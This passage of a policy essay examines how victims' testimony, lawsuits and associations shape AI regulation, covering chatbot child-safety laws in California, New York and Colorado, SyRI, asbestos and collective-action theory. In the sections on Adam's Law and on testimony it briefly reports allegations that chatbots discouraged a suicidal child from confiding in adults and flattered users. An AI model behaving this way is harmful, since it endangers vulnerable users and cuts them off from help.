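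All three bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that the shape of their AI policy is still unclear and that states may move faster. Disagreement over free speech still divides both parties. President Trump, who could veto a new law, has warned states not to regulate AI.

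State attorneys general have meanwhile turned to existing law. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in violation of state consumer protection laws. Like the case against Meta, this one could lead to a settlement with binding limits. The states would decide which limits to seek, and the families would depend on the states to represent them.

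Supporters of Adam's Law, the New York law and the Colorado law have each called theirs the strongest or most comprehensive in the country. The table compares all three measures with SB 243.

| Law | What families asked for | What it requires | Who can enforce it | Does any duty reach development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Garcia testified for safety rules on companion chatbots | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; a suicide protocol; extra protections for known minors, which Adam's Law replaces | People injured by a violation | No |
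| California, Adam's Law (2026) | The Raines' lawsuit sought age checks, refusals of self-harm questions and warnings; they later endorsed the bill | Risk assessment before release; audits; a crisis protocol; default time limits; measures against 14 kinds of behaviour | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents for some duties | Not directly, though companies may retrain models to comply |
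| New York (2026) | The Raines pressed lawmakers to protect minors from chatbots | Age checks; no "unsafe" features for minors, in 12 categories | Attorney general | Possibly, through the clause on engagement |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 (2026) | Montoya wanted a duty of care covering development, and fewer exemptions | Age estimates; disclosure; a suicide protocol; "technically feasible" measures against sexual content for minors | Attorney general | No |

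## What victims' testimony shows, and how far it should settle the remedy

Cynthia Montoya opposed Colorado's chatbot bill mainly because it contained no duty of care, while Adam Raine's parents endorsed Adam's Law, which also lacks a broad one. These parents did not doubt one another's injuries, but they disagreed about what a law needed to contain.

Testimony can help show that a harm occurs, how it occurs, and what would prevent it. A witness who is completely reliable about whether the harm occurs can still be mistaken about what would prevent it.

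### That a harm occurs

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. If a company said that its chatbot always refers suicidal children to a crisis line, the messages on a single child's phone could disprove it. Testimony also shows how bad an injury is, which a count of cases doesn't show.

Victims' testimony can't show how common the harm is, or whether a product raises the overall risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of them would die by suicide whatever ChatGPT did, and it may have talked others out of suicide. To learn whether ChatGPT makes suicide more likely on balance, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, which a parent's testimony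 can't do.

A legislature doesn't always need to know a chatbot's overall effect on children. If a chatbot discourages a boy from telling his mother that he is suicidal, that is worth forbidding even if the same product comforts many other children, because the company could remove the discouragement and keep the comfort. The overall effect matters much more for a rule that would keep children off chatbots altogether, since that rule would remove the comfort too.

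### How it occurs

People who live with a problem often know things about it that experts cannot observe. The best-known example is in the sociologist Steven Epstein's *Impure Science* (1996), a history of AIDS research and the activists who changed it. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein 1995) makes the central argument more briefly.

AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, reached American patients in 1987, and conflict soon arose over how researchers tested it and its successors. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, and usually neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting which. For someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment, this was a frightening gamble. Some participants had chemists analyse their capsules. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some of the drug,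 or secretly took medicines the trial prohibited. As a result, researchers could unknowingly be comparing two groups that had both taken AZT.

Activists knew about this because they and their friends were in the trials. They argued that a trial that patients found tolerable would produce better data, because patients would follow its rules. They also objected to excluding patients who took other medicines, since most people who eventually used the drug would be taking them too.

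These arguments would probably have had little effect if the activists had relied on experience alone. Many had no scientific training, so they taught themselves enough virology, statistics and trial design to argue with researchers on technical grounds. They also found allies among statisticians who already favoured simpler trials with broader entry rules. Activists eventually gained seats on the committees that planned government trials, and researchers widened the entry criteria and let more participants take other medication. *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the conflicts of this period with fundamentally changing how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operates.

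The activists' judgment was less reliable about when the FDA should approve a drug. Many wanted it to act on early signs, such as a rise in the immune cells that HIV destroys, instead of waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Then in 1993 the British and French Concorde trial reported that people who started AZT before they had symptoms had more of these cells but did not live longer than people who waited. The following year some prominent activists asked the FDA not to grant quick approval to a new drug, saquinavir, until its manufacturer had run a larger trial. Other activists objected strongly. People on both sides of this dispute lived with the disease, so they couldn't tell from their experience of it who was right.

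With chatbots, the closest equivalent to these patients is probably a teenager who formed a relationship with one and later ended it. She could explain why she kept going back and how she got around an age check. A bereaved parent may have the transcript and know what the family noticed at home, but she wasn't part of the conversation. Neither can see why the model produced a particular reply.

### What would prevent it

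On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air plane flying for Continental Airlines crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had let the plane fly too slowly and that the captain then responded wrongly to the stall warning. Relatives formed a group, Families of Continental Flight 3407, and within 18 months Congress passed a law that included much of what they asked for.

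Its best-known provision concerns co-pilots' flying experience. A rule that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued in 2013 raised the minimum for airline co-pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500 (Skift, 2013). The head of the FAA publicly credited the families with championing it. But both pilots of Flight 3407 would have met the new minimum. The captain had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to the NTSB's statement to the Senate, *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*.

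A rule can be worth having even if it wouldn't have prevented the accident that prompted it, because the next crash might involve a co-pilot with 300 hours. The rule also requires co-pilots to train and qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. The families argued that inexperience played a part even on Flight 3407. *Experience, Maturity Was Needed for First Officer to Intervene* (2010), their press release after the NTSB's final report, takes its title from the board's chair. If this argument supports any minimum, it supports one higher than 1,500 hours, because the first officer who failed to intervene had flown 2,244.

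In *Flight 3407 Families Receive Strong Support on 7th Anniversary Trip to DC* (2016), the families also pointed to results, describing the years since the crash as an unprecedented era of safety for regional airlines. Regional airlines had no other crash on this scale until January 2025, when an army helicopter collided with an airliner over Washington. This record is good, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the hours requirement in particular, because new rules on fatigue and training came in during the same years and fatal crashes were already rare.

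The evidence against the rule is stronger. Randy Babbitt, who led the FAA while Congress was considering the law, said that flight hours alone might not guarantee proficiency, according to AVweb's *Bill Sets 1500-Hour Minimum For Commercial 121 Pilots (Corrected)*. The aviation magazine Flying argued that the quality of training matters far more. In its economic analysis of the final rule, the FAA could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. According to *Commercial pilots to face stricter FAA rules*, military pilots need only 750 hours and graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation need 1,000, so the FAA accepts that good training can replace much of the flying.

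The families seem to have understood the crash. Their plan, *Gameplan for Aviation Safety Improvements*, also called for limits on fatigue, better remedial training and a central database of pilots' records. The database was closely relevant, since the captain had failed three flight tests before Colgan hired him. John Loftus, one of the relatives who went to testify before the House of Representatives, had a claim to be heard because he had lost his daughter Madeline. He was qualified to judge how airlines should train their crews because he had also been a Continental pilot.

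Legislators could ask whether a remedy that victims propose would have prevented those victims' own injuries. If not, the remedy may still be justified, but its supporters need other evidence. Parts of Adam's Law pass this test easily, such as the clause on chatbots that discourage a child from confiding in an adult. Nobody knows whether the two-hour daily cap would have helped Adam, and it wasn't among the main demands in his parents' lawsuit.

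### The effect of a single named victim

Critics of laws named after victims often assume that one sympathetic story overpowers everyone's judgement. The classic evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In the study, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each earned $5 for an unrelated survey and could then donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who saw a photograph and short description of one hungry girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read facts about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

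Other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people give more to identified victims. They gave the girl only $1.36, while gifts in response to the facts hardly changed, at $1.26. If this result held for politics, warning legislators about this tendency might make them care less about the victim who is testifying without making them care more about anyone else.

Later research gives good reason to doubt the original effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the two appeals differed in several ways besides identifying a victim. The girl's appeal had a picture, told a story and explained how the money would help her, whereas the other listed facts. In a meta-analysis of 41 comparisons, Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and giving, so identification explained about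 a quarter of 1% of the variation in giving. The correlation was 0.10 when the appeal identified a single victim, but identifying a group seemed, if anything, to reduce giving.

Even the small average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, corrected the meta-analysis for this and got a correlation of 0.002. They also ran a preregistered replication of Small and colleagues' experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. They estimated that identification explained none of the variation, with an upper bound of 0.3%. The donations were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently with real money.

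All of these experiments are indirect evidence about legislation, because a donor decides what to do with a few dollars of her own, while a legislator decides what to forbid other people to do, usually after hearing from opponents. Hart and colleagues measured support for policies as well as donations in two experiments, with 924 and 1,085 Americans, and found no significant difference between one victim and many. Some earlier studies they review found that a story about one poor person lowered support for welfare compared with information about poverty in general, possibly because readers blamed the person for being poor.

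Experiments on named bills are more directly relevant. The psychologist Krystia Reed and her colleagues asked more than 670 people to vote on a proposed law, with or without a victim's name and story. The named version won significantly more support, according to UTEP's *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support*. The design can't quite show that the effect bypasses rational evaluation of the policy almost entirely, as ScienceBlog describes it. A story also tells readers what problem the bill is meant to solve, which gives them a rational reason to support it.

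The criminologist Kelly Socia surveyed 1,000 American adults about a law against distracted driving. Naming the law after a victim increased support overall, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Kelly Socia*. Legislators may respond differently from the public.

A law's name is also poor evidence of who shaped it. *What's in a Name*, an analysis of American federal laws named after victims, concludes that lawmakers mostly used the names to pass measures they already wanted. More than half of these laws had failed before without a victim's name, although many bills fail the first time and pass later for other reasons. Adam's Law partly fits this pattern. The lawmakers who wrote it had been working on chatbot bills before the Raines sued, but the family's allegations seem to have influenced its list of forbidden behaviour.

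### Grief, moral panic and free speech

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, thinks legislators are overreacting to chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), she writes that every new technology triggers a "legislative reflex" to protect children, and she warns against moral panic. She opposes age checks for all users, time limits set by law and bans for minors, and she thinks lawmakers are unfairly blaming chatbots' tendency to flatter. But she accepts that recent child suicides show a clear need for effective rules, and she wants companies to address conversations about suicide.

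Ambrose doesn't blame grieving parents, but a critic could extend her argument to them. A mother who has lost a child will compare any restriction with that death, so almost any inconvenience to others will seem justified. The law may then restrict far too much, or restrict the wrong thing.

Caylee's Law shows how badly targeted a rule prompted by one victim's case can be. After a Florida jury in 2011 acquitted Casey Anthony of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Caylee, legislators in many states proposed making it a crime to fail to report a child's death within an hour. Welty (2011), in *Laws Named After Victims*, relays the legal scholar Ilya Somin's objection that if a baby died in the night and her parents found her only in the morning, it would be unclear whether they had already broken the law.

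The demand for Caylee's Law came mostly from strangers who had followed the trial, so their outrage explains it better than grief does. The Flight 3407 families spent years working on pilot records and fatigue, long after most of the public had lost interest. Grief can give people a reason to learn a dull subject thoroughly. The companies on the other side also have strong motives, and legislators usually respond by checking their evidence. It is sensible to check a parent's evidence in the same way.

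The moral-panic objection is strongest against a complete ban for minors, which would also cut off children whom chatbots help. It is much weaker against the time limit in Adam's Law, because a parent can change it. Ambrose herself wants companies to offer parents time limits. Her position differs from the law mainly on what should happen when a parent does nothing, and a default limit seems a modest thing to impose on families who never open the settings.

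A well-aimed rule could still violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had studies linking the games to aggression, but the court held that they did not show the games caused it. Testimony about individual children would be unlikely to prove that either.

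State courts have protected even some speech in favour of suicide. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that the state could not make it a crime to encourage or advise suicide, but that it could punish assisting it. The case concerned William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse who had urged strangers on the internet to kill themselves. Civil libertarians also worry that a company afraid of penalties might program its chatbot to refuse any discussion of suicide, and that a frightened teenager would then lose a place to ask for help.

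The best reply is to aim the rule at what the chatbot does to the child. Giving a suicidal boy practical help with suicide looks much more like assisting than expressing an opinion, so the Minnesota ruling would leave room to forbid it. Courts also allow some restrictions for children that they would reject for adults. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. This reply protects New York's clause on facilitating self-harm better than its clause on chatbots presenting outputs as their own opinions. Detailed testimony can help legislatures write narrower rules by showing which behaviour injured someone.

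### The costs of testifying and the choice of witnesses

Gaining influence through testimony is hard on witnesses. A parent who testifies has to describe the worst event of her life to strangers, often several times, and may then read strangers' opinions of her as a mother. Hibakusha risked their jobs and marriages by speaking. The Flight 3407 families were still travelling to Washington seven years after the crash to defend a law they had already won.

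Suing can be even more intrusive, because the defendant may demand private records. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial service, along with any videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. A company has a legitimate interest in other possible causes of a death, but another bereaved family who read that report might reasonably decide not to sue. The Texan mother who testified to the Senate in 2025 withheld her name. Anonymity protects a witness's family but makes her account harder for outsiders to check.

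These demands exclude some people before anyone chooses who will take part. Someone with an insecure job or a sick child at home can't spend years lobbying. The AIDS treatment activists Epstein studied were mostly white, educated gay men, and other people with AIDS complained that the research agenda reflected this.

Campaigners tend to choose the witnesses the public will most easily pity. This makes tactical sense, because Socia found that the effect of naming a law after a victim varied with the victim's race, gender and age, so a campaign could lose support by choosing the "wrong" person. But the choice can also influence whom the law protects. An adult's death, such as that of Jonathan Gavalas, raises harder questions about personal responsibility and free speech than a child's does. That gives campaigns a reason to lead with a child, which may help explain why the new state laws do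 so little for adults.

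## Harm that its victims cannot see or trace

People cannot testify about harm they don't know they have suffered. Landmine survivors could notice their injuries and trace them to their cause, and Robodebt's victims at least received a letter. Harm from an AI system can be much harder to notice or trace.

Sometimes a person doesn't know that an AI system affected her. For instance, government software might give a benefit claimant a high fraud risk score, which leads an inspector to visit her home. She may blame the visit on bad luck or a spiteful neighbour.

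Some people suspect that an AI system was involved but can't show that it caused their injury. Derek Mobley, an American jobseeker, says that employers using screening software from the company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so he had good reason to suspect a machine. But the rejections alone didn't show discrimination, because a weak candidate would also get them, and Mobley could not see how the software had treated other applicants. He sued Workday for discrimination, which the company denies.

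The injury can also appear years later. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, although the study was not a randomised trial and the patients in the two periods may have differed. A missed growth can take ten years to become a cancer, and the patient would have no reason to blame an AI tool that was not used in her examination.

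### Asbestos and delayed injury

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a worker breathes in asbestos. By then the worker may have retired and the employer may have closed.

Irving Selikoff, a New York doctor, used a trade union's records to get round this problem. He and his colleagues traced 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943 and compared their deaths up to the end of 1962 with those of American men in general. At national rates, six or seven of them would have died from cancers of the lung and its lining, but 45 did. No worker could have discovered this excess from his own illness, because men in every trade get lung cancer.

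Courts also made it easier to sue. Clarence Borel had installed insulation for 33 years and could not show whose asbestos had made him ill. In 1973 a federal appeals court still upheld a verdict against several manufacturers, because a jury could reasonably find that each had contributed to his illness. A similar rule might help someone rejected by several hiring systems, but she would first have to show that the systems were doing something wrong.

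National bans came much later than the science. Britain regulated asbestos dust in 1931 but did not ban the last common form, chrysotile, until 1999. In France, victims and campaigners founded a national association, ANDEVA, in early 1996 and began bringing legal cases. The government announced a ban that July. The association probably affected the timing, though an official scientific review published the same week also gave the government a reason to act.

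The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court threw out most of the rule two years later because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome measure would be inadequate. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, giving some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to convert their plants. The agency told a court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, but dropped the plan in July. The rule was then still in force, and an industry challenge was pending in a federal appeals court.

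Asbestos victims had two advantages that people harmed by AI mostly lack. Mesothelioma has few other causes, so a diagnosis is strong evidence of exposure, whereas unemployment and depression have many causes. Selikoff also had a list of exposed people, but nobody keeps a comparable list of the workers a particular hiring model has scored.

### Woburn and popular epidemiology

Residents sometimes have to make the list themselves. Anne Anderson's son Jimmy fell ill with leukaemia in Woburn, Massachusetts, in 1972. She kept meeting local parents whose children had the disease, and suspected the tap water, which smelled and tasted bad. Officials dismissed the idea. In 1979 the state found industrial solvents in two of the city's wells and closed them. Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, then gathered reports from families and marked the cases on a map, which showed 12 children with leukaemia,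 half of whom lived close together.

The sociologist Phil Brown called this kind of work popular epidemiology. Ordinary people collect data on an illness and recruit experts to help explain it. Besides testifying, they look for a pattern that no single family could see.

But a pattern on a map may be due to chance. State investigators confirmed the 12 cases and calculated that a city of Woburn's size should have had 5.3 over the same period. If cases occur independently, a city with an expected count of 5.3 will have 12 or more about once in 120 times. Massachusetts has 351 cities and towns, so if they were all the size of Woburn, about three of them would have an excess this large by chance alone, and those are the places where residents would draw maps.

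A map therefore needs to be tested with information other than the cluster that prompted it. Two Harvard statisticians, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos, worked with residents to do this. Volunteers telephoned more than 5,000 households about their children's health, and the researchers compared the answers with estimates of how much water each part of the city had received from the two wells each year. If the wells were harmless, children who got more water from them should have been no sicker than the rest. The researchers found that leukaemia was more common among children with more access to the wells' water.

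Critics objected that volunteers from a frightened city had gathered the data. A later state study compared 19 children with leukaemia with 37 healthy children. It estimated that exposure during the mother's pregnancy raised the odds of the disease about eightfold, but the margin of error ran from a slight reduction to a 95-fold increase. The risk did rise with estimated exposure. The case against the wells is therefore fairly good, but even one of the best-known clusters in the United States involved too few children to settle the question.

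Investigations of suspected cancer clusters rarely find a cause for the people who report them. Michael Goodman and colleagues (2012) reviewed 428 such investigations in the United States. Investigators confirmed an excess for 72 of the 567 types of cancer they examined, linked three of these to a suspected exposure, and found a clear cause for only one.

Rejected jobseekers could pool their experiences as Woburn's families did. But if only rejected people join, the pool will show a 100% rejection rate even if the system is fair. A useful test would also need records of the successful applicants and of everyone's qualifications, which the employer or software company holds. In Woburn, by contrast, anyone could gather much of the evidence by making enough telephone calls.

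### The SyRI judgment

A court can sometimes avoid having to identify victims by asking whether the government can justify the system. A Dutch court did this with SyRI, a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020) reports that the Dutch parliament authorised SyRI with no votes against, despite objections from the data protection authority.

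SyRI combined records from bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax office. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that they left out. The system awarded points for signs of possible fraud, and more for rarer signs. If someone's score passed a threshold, an analyst reviewed the case and could issue a risk report, which remained on a register for up to two years. People could ask to see the register, but the law did not require anyone to tell them they were on it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* adds that they could not find out why the system had flagged them.

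In March 2018 a group of organisations and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out who could bring the case. The court turned the writers away because they had no evidence suggesting that SyRI had processed their data, which was nearly impossible for anyone to show because the system worked in secret. The claimant with the closest connection to the people SyRI examined was probably a national council representing benefit recipients, but the court refused it too because it was a consultative body without legal personality.

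The court accepted four other organisations as claimants. Dutch law lets a group with a suitable charter sue to protect the interests of the people it represents. One of the four, Privacy First, exists to protect the privacy of everyone in the country. No resident of a targeted neighbourhood was a claimant, so the residents were represented only by others.

Once the case could go ahead, the secrecy counted against the state. The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but it would not disclose the risk model, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court replied that it therefore couldn't check this claim, or whether the model linked poverty or an immigrant background to fraud. That was a real danger because the state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The lack of evidence about the model would have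 defeated an individual who sued over a risk score, but here it defeated the state, which had to show that its interference with privacy was justified.

The judges accepted that fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But they held that this law struck the wrong balance under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, because nobody outside the government could verify what the system did. They ruled that the sections on SyRI were not binding on the four organisations or anyone they represented, which meant almost everybody, since Privacy First represents all Dutch citizens.

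The people SyRI had flagged got less from the ruling. The court gave them no compensation and refused to order the government to destroy the data or publish the risk models, so they could not learn from the judgment whether the system had wronged them.

Residents had more influence outside the courtroom, where they could act like any other exposed group once someone had told them about the system. The FNV, the largest Dutch trade union, joined the case in 2018 and contacted people in the Rotterdam neighbourhoods where the state was using SyRI. Volunteers handed out leaflets and organised a meeting. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee describes a resident named Cor who learned about SyRI at a meeting and then spoke regularly to the press. According to Privacy First, residents protested in early 2019, and the mayor later ended the project because he doubted it was legal. He did so in July 2019,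 seven months before the judgment.

The judgment limited the deployment of one system. The state did not appeal, but it said it would continue to explore risk models in social security. Another law took effect in March 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). It covers data sharing within four partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime. The FNV opposed this law even though, according to the trade publication Computable, it does require that people be notified when the partners exchange their data.

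### An association without individual victims

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to climate change in 2024. KlimaSeniorinnen, a Swiss association, argued that Switzerland was doing too little to protect its members from the effects of global warming. The association had over 2,500 members, all women aged 64 or over, according to Greenpeace's *Victory for Swiss senior women for climate protection*. Four older women also sued in their own names.

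An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights normally has to be a victim of the violation. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court set an especially high threshold for individuals in climate cases. They must face intense exposure to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection. None of the four women who applied as individuals met it. If ordinary exposure had been enough, almost anyone in Europe could have sued, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow an *actio popularis*, a case that any member of the public may bring in the general interest.

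The association could sue on its members' behalf even though they could not sue for themselves. It had to be lawfully established, have a relevant purpose and genuinely represent the people affected, but it did not have to show that any one member was a victim. The result looks odd, because if none of the 2,500 members is a victim, it is not obvious that their association is one. The best defence of the rule is practical. Someone has to be able to go to court over a serious threat, and an association with a defined purpose and membership is easier to hold to account than whoever files first.

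The court ruled in favor of KlimaSeniorinnen. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, partly because the country had never quantified its limits on emissions, and that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to examine the association's case. But it left Switzerland considerable freedom to choose which measures to take. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

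Governments supervise compliance through the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which examined the case for a second time in September 2025 (Council of Europe's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025)). The association was still pressing its case in January 2026, in its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (KlimaSeniorinnen, 2026). Supervision was still under way in August 2026, more than two years after the judgment, when the committee received *National climate advisory bodies* (Averchenkova, 2026), a submission on how to design such bodies.

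An association of people exposed to AI could not simply rely on this precedent. The court tied its rules on standing to the special features of climate change, and it had compelling scientific evidence of the danger. The evidence on most slow harms from AI is much thinner. Because the Convention binds states, the association would also have to argue that a government had failed to regulate a company. Still, it would have a stronger claim to represent exposed people than SyRI's opponents in court, who were proxies, because it would be speaking for its own members.

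### Notice, explanation and complaint

Someone who doesn't know that an AI system judged her first needs to be told. Governments have found it easier to keep records for themselves than to notify people. US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 memorandum added a duty to notify people, and that its replacement in April 2025 removed this duty but kept the lists.

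Their study examines what a person can do under state AI policies. They read 49 documents from 19 states, checked the legal status of North Carolina's main instruments as of 8 September 2026, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI council. A benefits claimant in North Carolina has a general right of appeal, but the researchers found no instrument in force in their collection that gave her an AI-specific right to learn that the state had used AI, challenge the AI's role or have its error corrected. State policy instructs agencies to give notice but also states that it creates no enforceable right.

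The finding is about North Carolina, where 31 of the documents come from. The collection has only one report from each of 18 other states, which is too little to show that claimants elsewhere lack such a right. Colorado, for example, passed a law in May 2026 that gives consumers notice, correction and human review, though only the attorney general can enforce it.

The study also found that North Carolina's one enforceable AI-specific remedy covers sexual images, which involve an identifiable victim and a deliberate offender. For harms from the state's own software, it found only recommendations. This is consistent with legislators responding mainly to visible harm, but evidence from one state can't establish the pattern.

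*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries, using data up to September 2025, and found that fewer than one in five require their governments to disclose the algorithms they use.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or public benefits eligibility, to make or help make decisions about them. But the EU has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only listed high-risk systems, and the EU has also postponed the rules that classify them. People may therefore be unable to use the right before December 2027.

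Since August 2026, individuals and organisations have also had the right to complain to a national regulator. They need only grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, so an association could complain without identifying a victim, as in the SyRI case. But the regulator does not have to give the complainant a remedy, and there are fewer duties to break until the high-risk ones begin.

Older European data protection law already helps some people. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman was entitled to an understandable account of how an automated credit check had used her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of the check. But she knew she had been refused, and an explanation given afterwards can't help someone who never thinks to ask for one. It also reveals little about whether the system treats a whole group unfairly.

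### Incident reports, audits and access to data

Incident reporting could collect many people's suspicions in one place. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, accepts reports of suspected side effects without proof that the medicine caused them. Analysts then look for medicines with unexpectedly many reports. An AI version would need each report to identify the system involved, which Gaikwad and colleagues suggest doing by linking complaints to public inventories. It would still miss people who don't notice they have been harmed. A North Carolina bill would make developers report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, but it has not advanced since March 2025.

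An audit can find harm that no one has noticed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing this bias would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra care from 18% to 47%.

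No patient could have detected the bias from her own treatment. The researchers found it because a large hospital gave them both the scores and the patients' medical records, complete data that rejected jobseekers lack. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to reduce the bias, but it did so voluntarily.

Outsiders rarely have a right to such data. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover an employer's hiring software or a welfare office's risk scores. Regulators could run audits themselves, but Adams and colleagues found independent AI oversight bodies in only 28 of the 135 countries.

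Tracing injuries that take years to appear also requires someone to keep the evidence. Under the AI Act, a company must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but the logs of its use must be kept for only six months unless another law requires longer. Selikoff could study men who had started work before 1943 because their union still had its membership records two decades later.

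## Harm spread over many people who do not know each other

Even when good records show who caused a harm, each person may have lost too little to act on it. Suppose a phone company's AI system wrongly adds a dollar to every customer's bill. The customers can see the charge and know whom to blame. But hardly any of them will spend an afternoon getting the dollar back, let alone campaign for a rule against such charges, so the company might keep millions of dollars.

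### Olson's condition

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why large groups so often fail to act. A limit on what a company may do is an example of a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits from it, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Each member would therefore prefer the others to pay. Somebody will pay for the whole thing alone only if

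F > C / V

where C is the total cost, V is the gain to the whole group, and F is the fraction of that gain that goes to this one person. In other words, her own share of the gain has to exceed the entire cost.

Suppose an AI system will cause $10 million in losses unless a $50,000 campaign stops it. If the loss falls equally on 100 people, each stands to lose $100,000, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $50,000 ahead. Paying alone is worthwhile as long as fewer than 200 people share the loss equally. If 10 million people share it equally, each stands to lose $1 and nobody will pay. Half a cent from each would cover the campaign, but finding and persuading them would cost far more than $50,000.

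Groups somewhat above the line can still cover the cost. If 1,000 people each have $10,000 at stake, six of them could split the cost and all gain, but they would have to find each other and agree on who pays.

The example assumes that the campaign is certain to work. If it had a one-in-ten chance of working, a person with $100,000 at stake could expect only $10,000, and the line would fall from 200 people to 20. Olson adds that people in small groups may also hold back in the hope that someone else will pay. Even when one person pays, she has no reason to keep paying once she has as much of the good as she wants for herself, so the group may end up with a weaker rule than the one that would suit it best.

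Larger groups do have some advantages. Joan Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that a larger group can be more effective than a smaller one if the burden of lobbying rises steeply enough as each person does more of it. If the burden grows with the square of the hours worked, one person who lobbies for 100 hours bears a burden of 10,000, while 100 people who lobby for an hour each bear 100 in total. But someone who has lost a dollar may not give even an hour. Olson allowed that voting and signing petitions take so little effort that people do them without weighing the return, and that politicians may pass laws that benefit an unorganised group in order to win its votes.

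### Who gains from a limit and who pays for it

The political scientist James Q. Wilson considered how widely a policy spreads both its costs and its benefits. The examples in the table come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications rules) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
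| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

Most limits on AI resemble closing a tax loophole, since they would benefit a great many people while a few companies would bear most of the costs. The same was true of earlier limits on air pollution. According to the political scientist Shep Melnick, Olson's theory implies that lawmakers will neglect clean air, because each citizen gains only a little while the costs fall on a few companies. Yet the US Senate passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with no votes against. Wilson attributes such laws to policy entrepreneurs, who are politicians, journalists or activists who take up the cause of people who have not organised. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s.

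Some AI disputes belong elsewhere in the table. A rule about digital copies of actors mostly benefits actors, who can fight the studios as one interest group against another. People living near a proposed data centre also face a concentrated harm and can easily find each other.

### Ways round the problem

A policy entrepreneur can act without the group's money because she gets something else in return, such as votes or a reputation. The group then depends on her staying interested.

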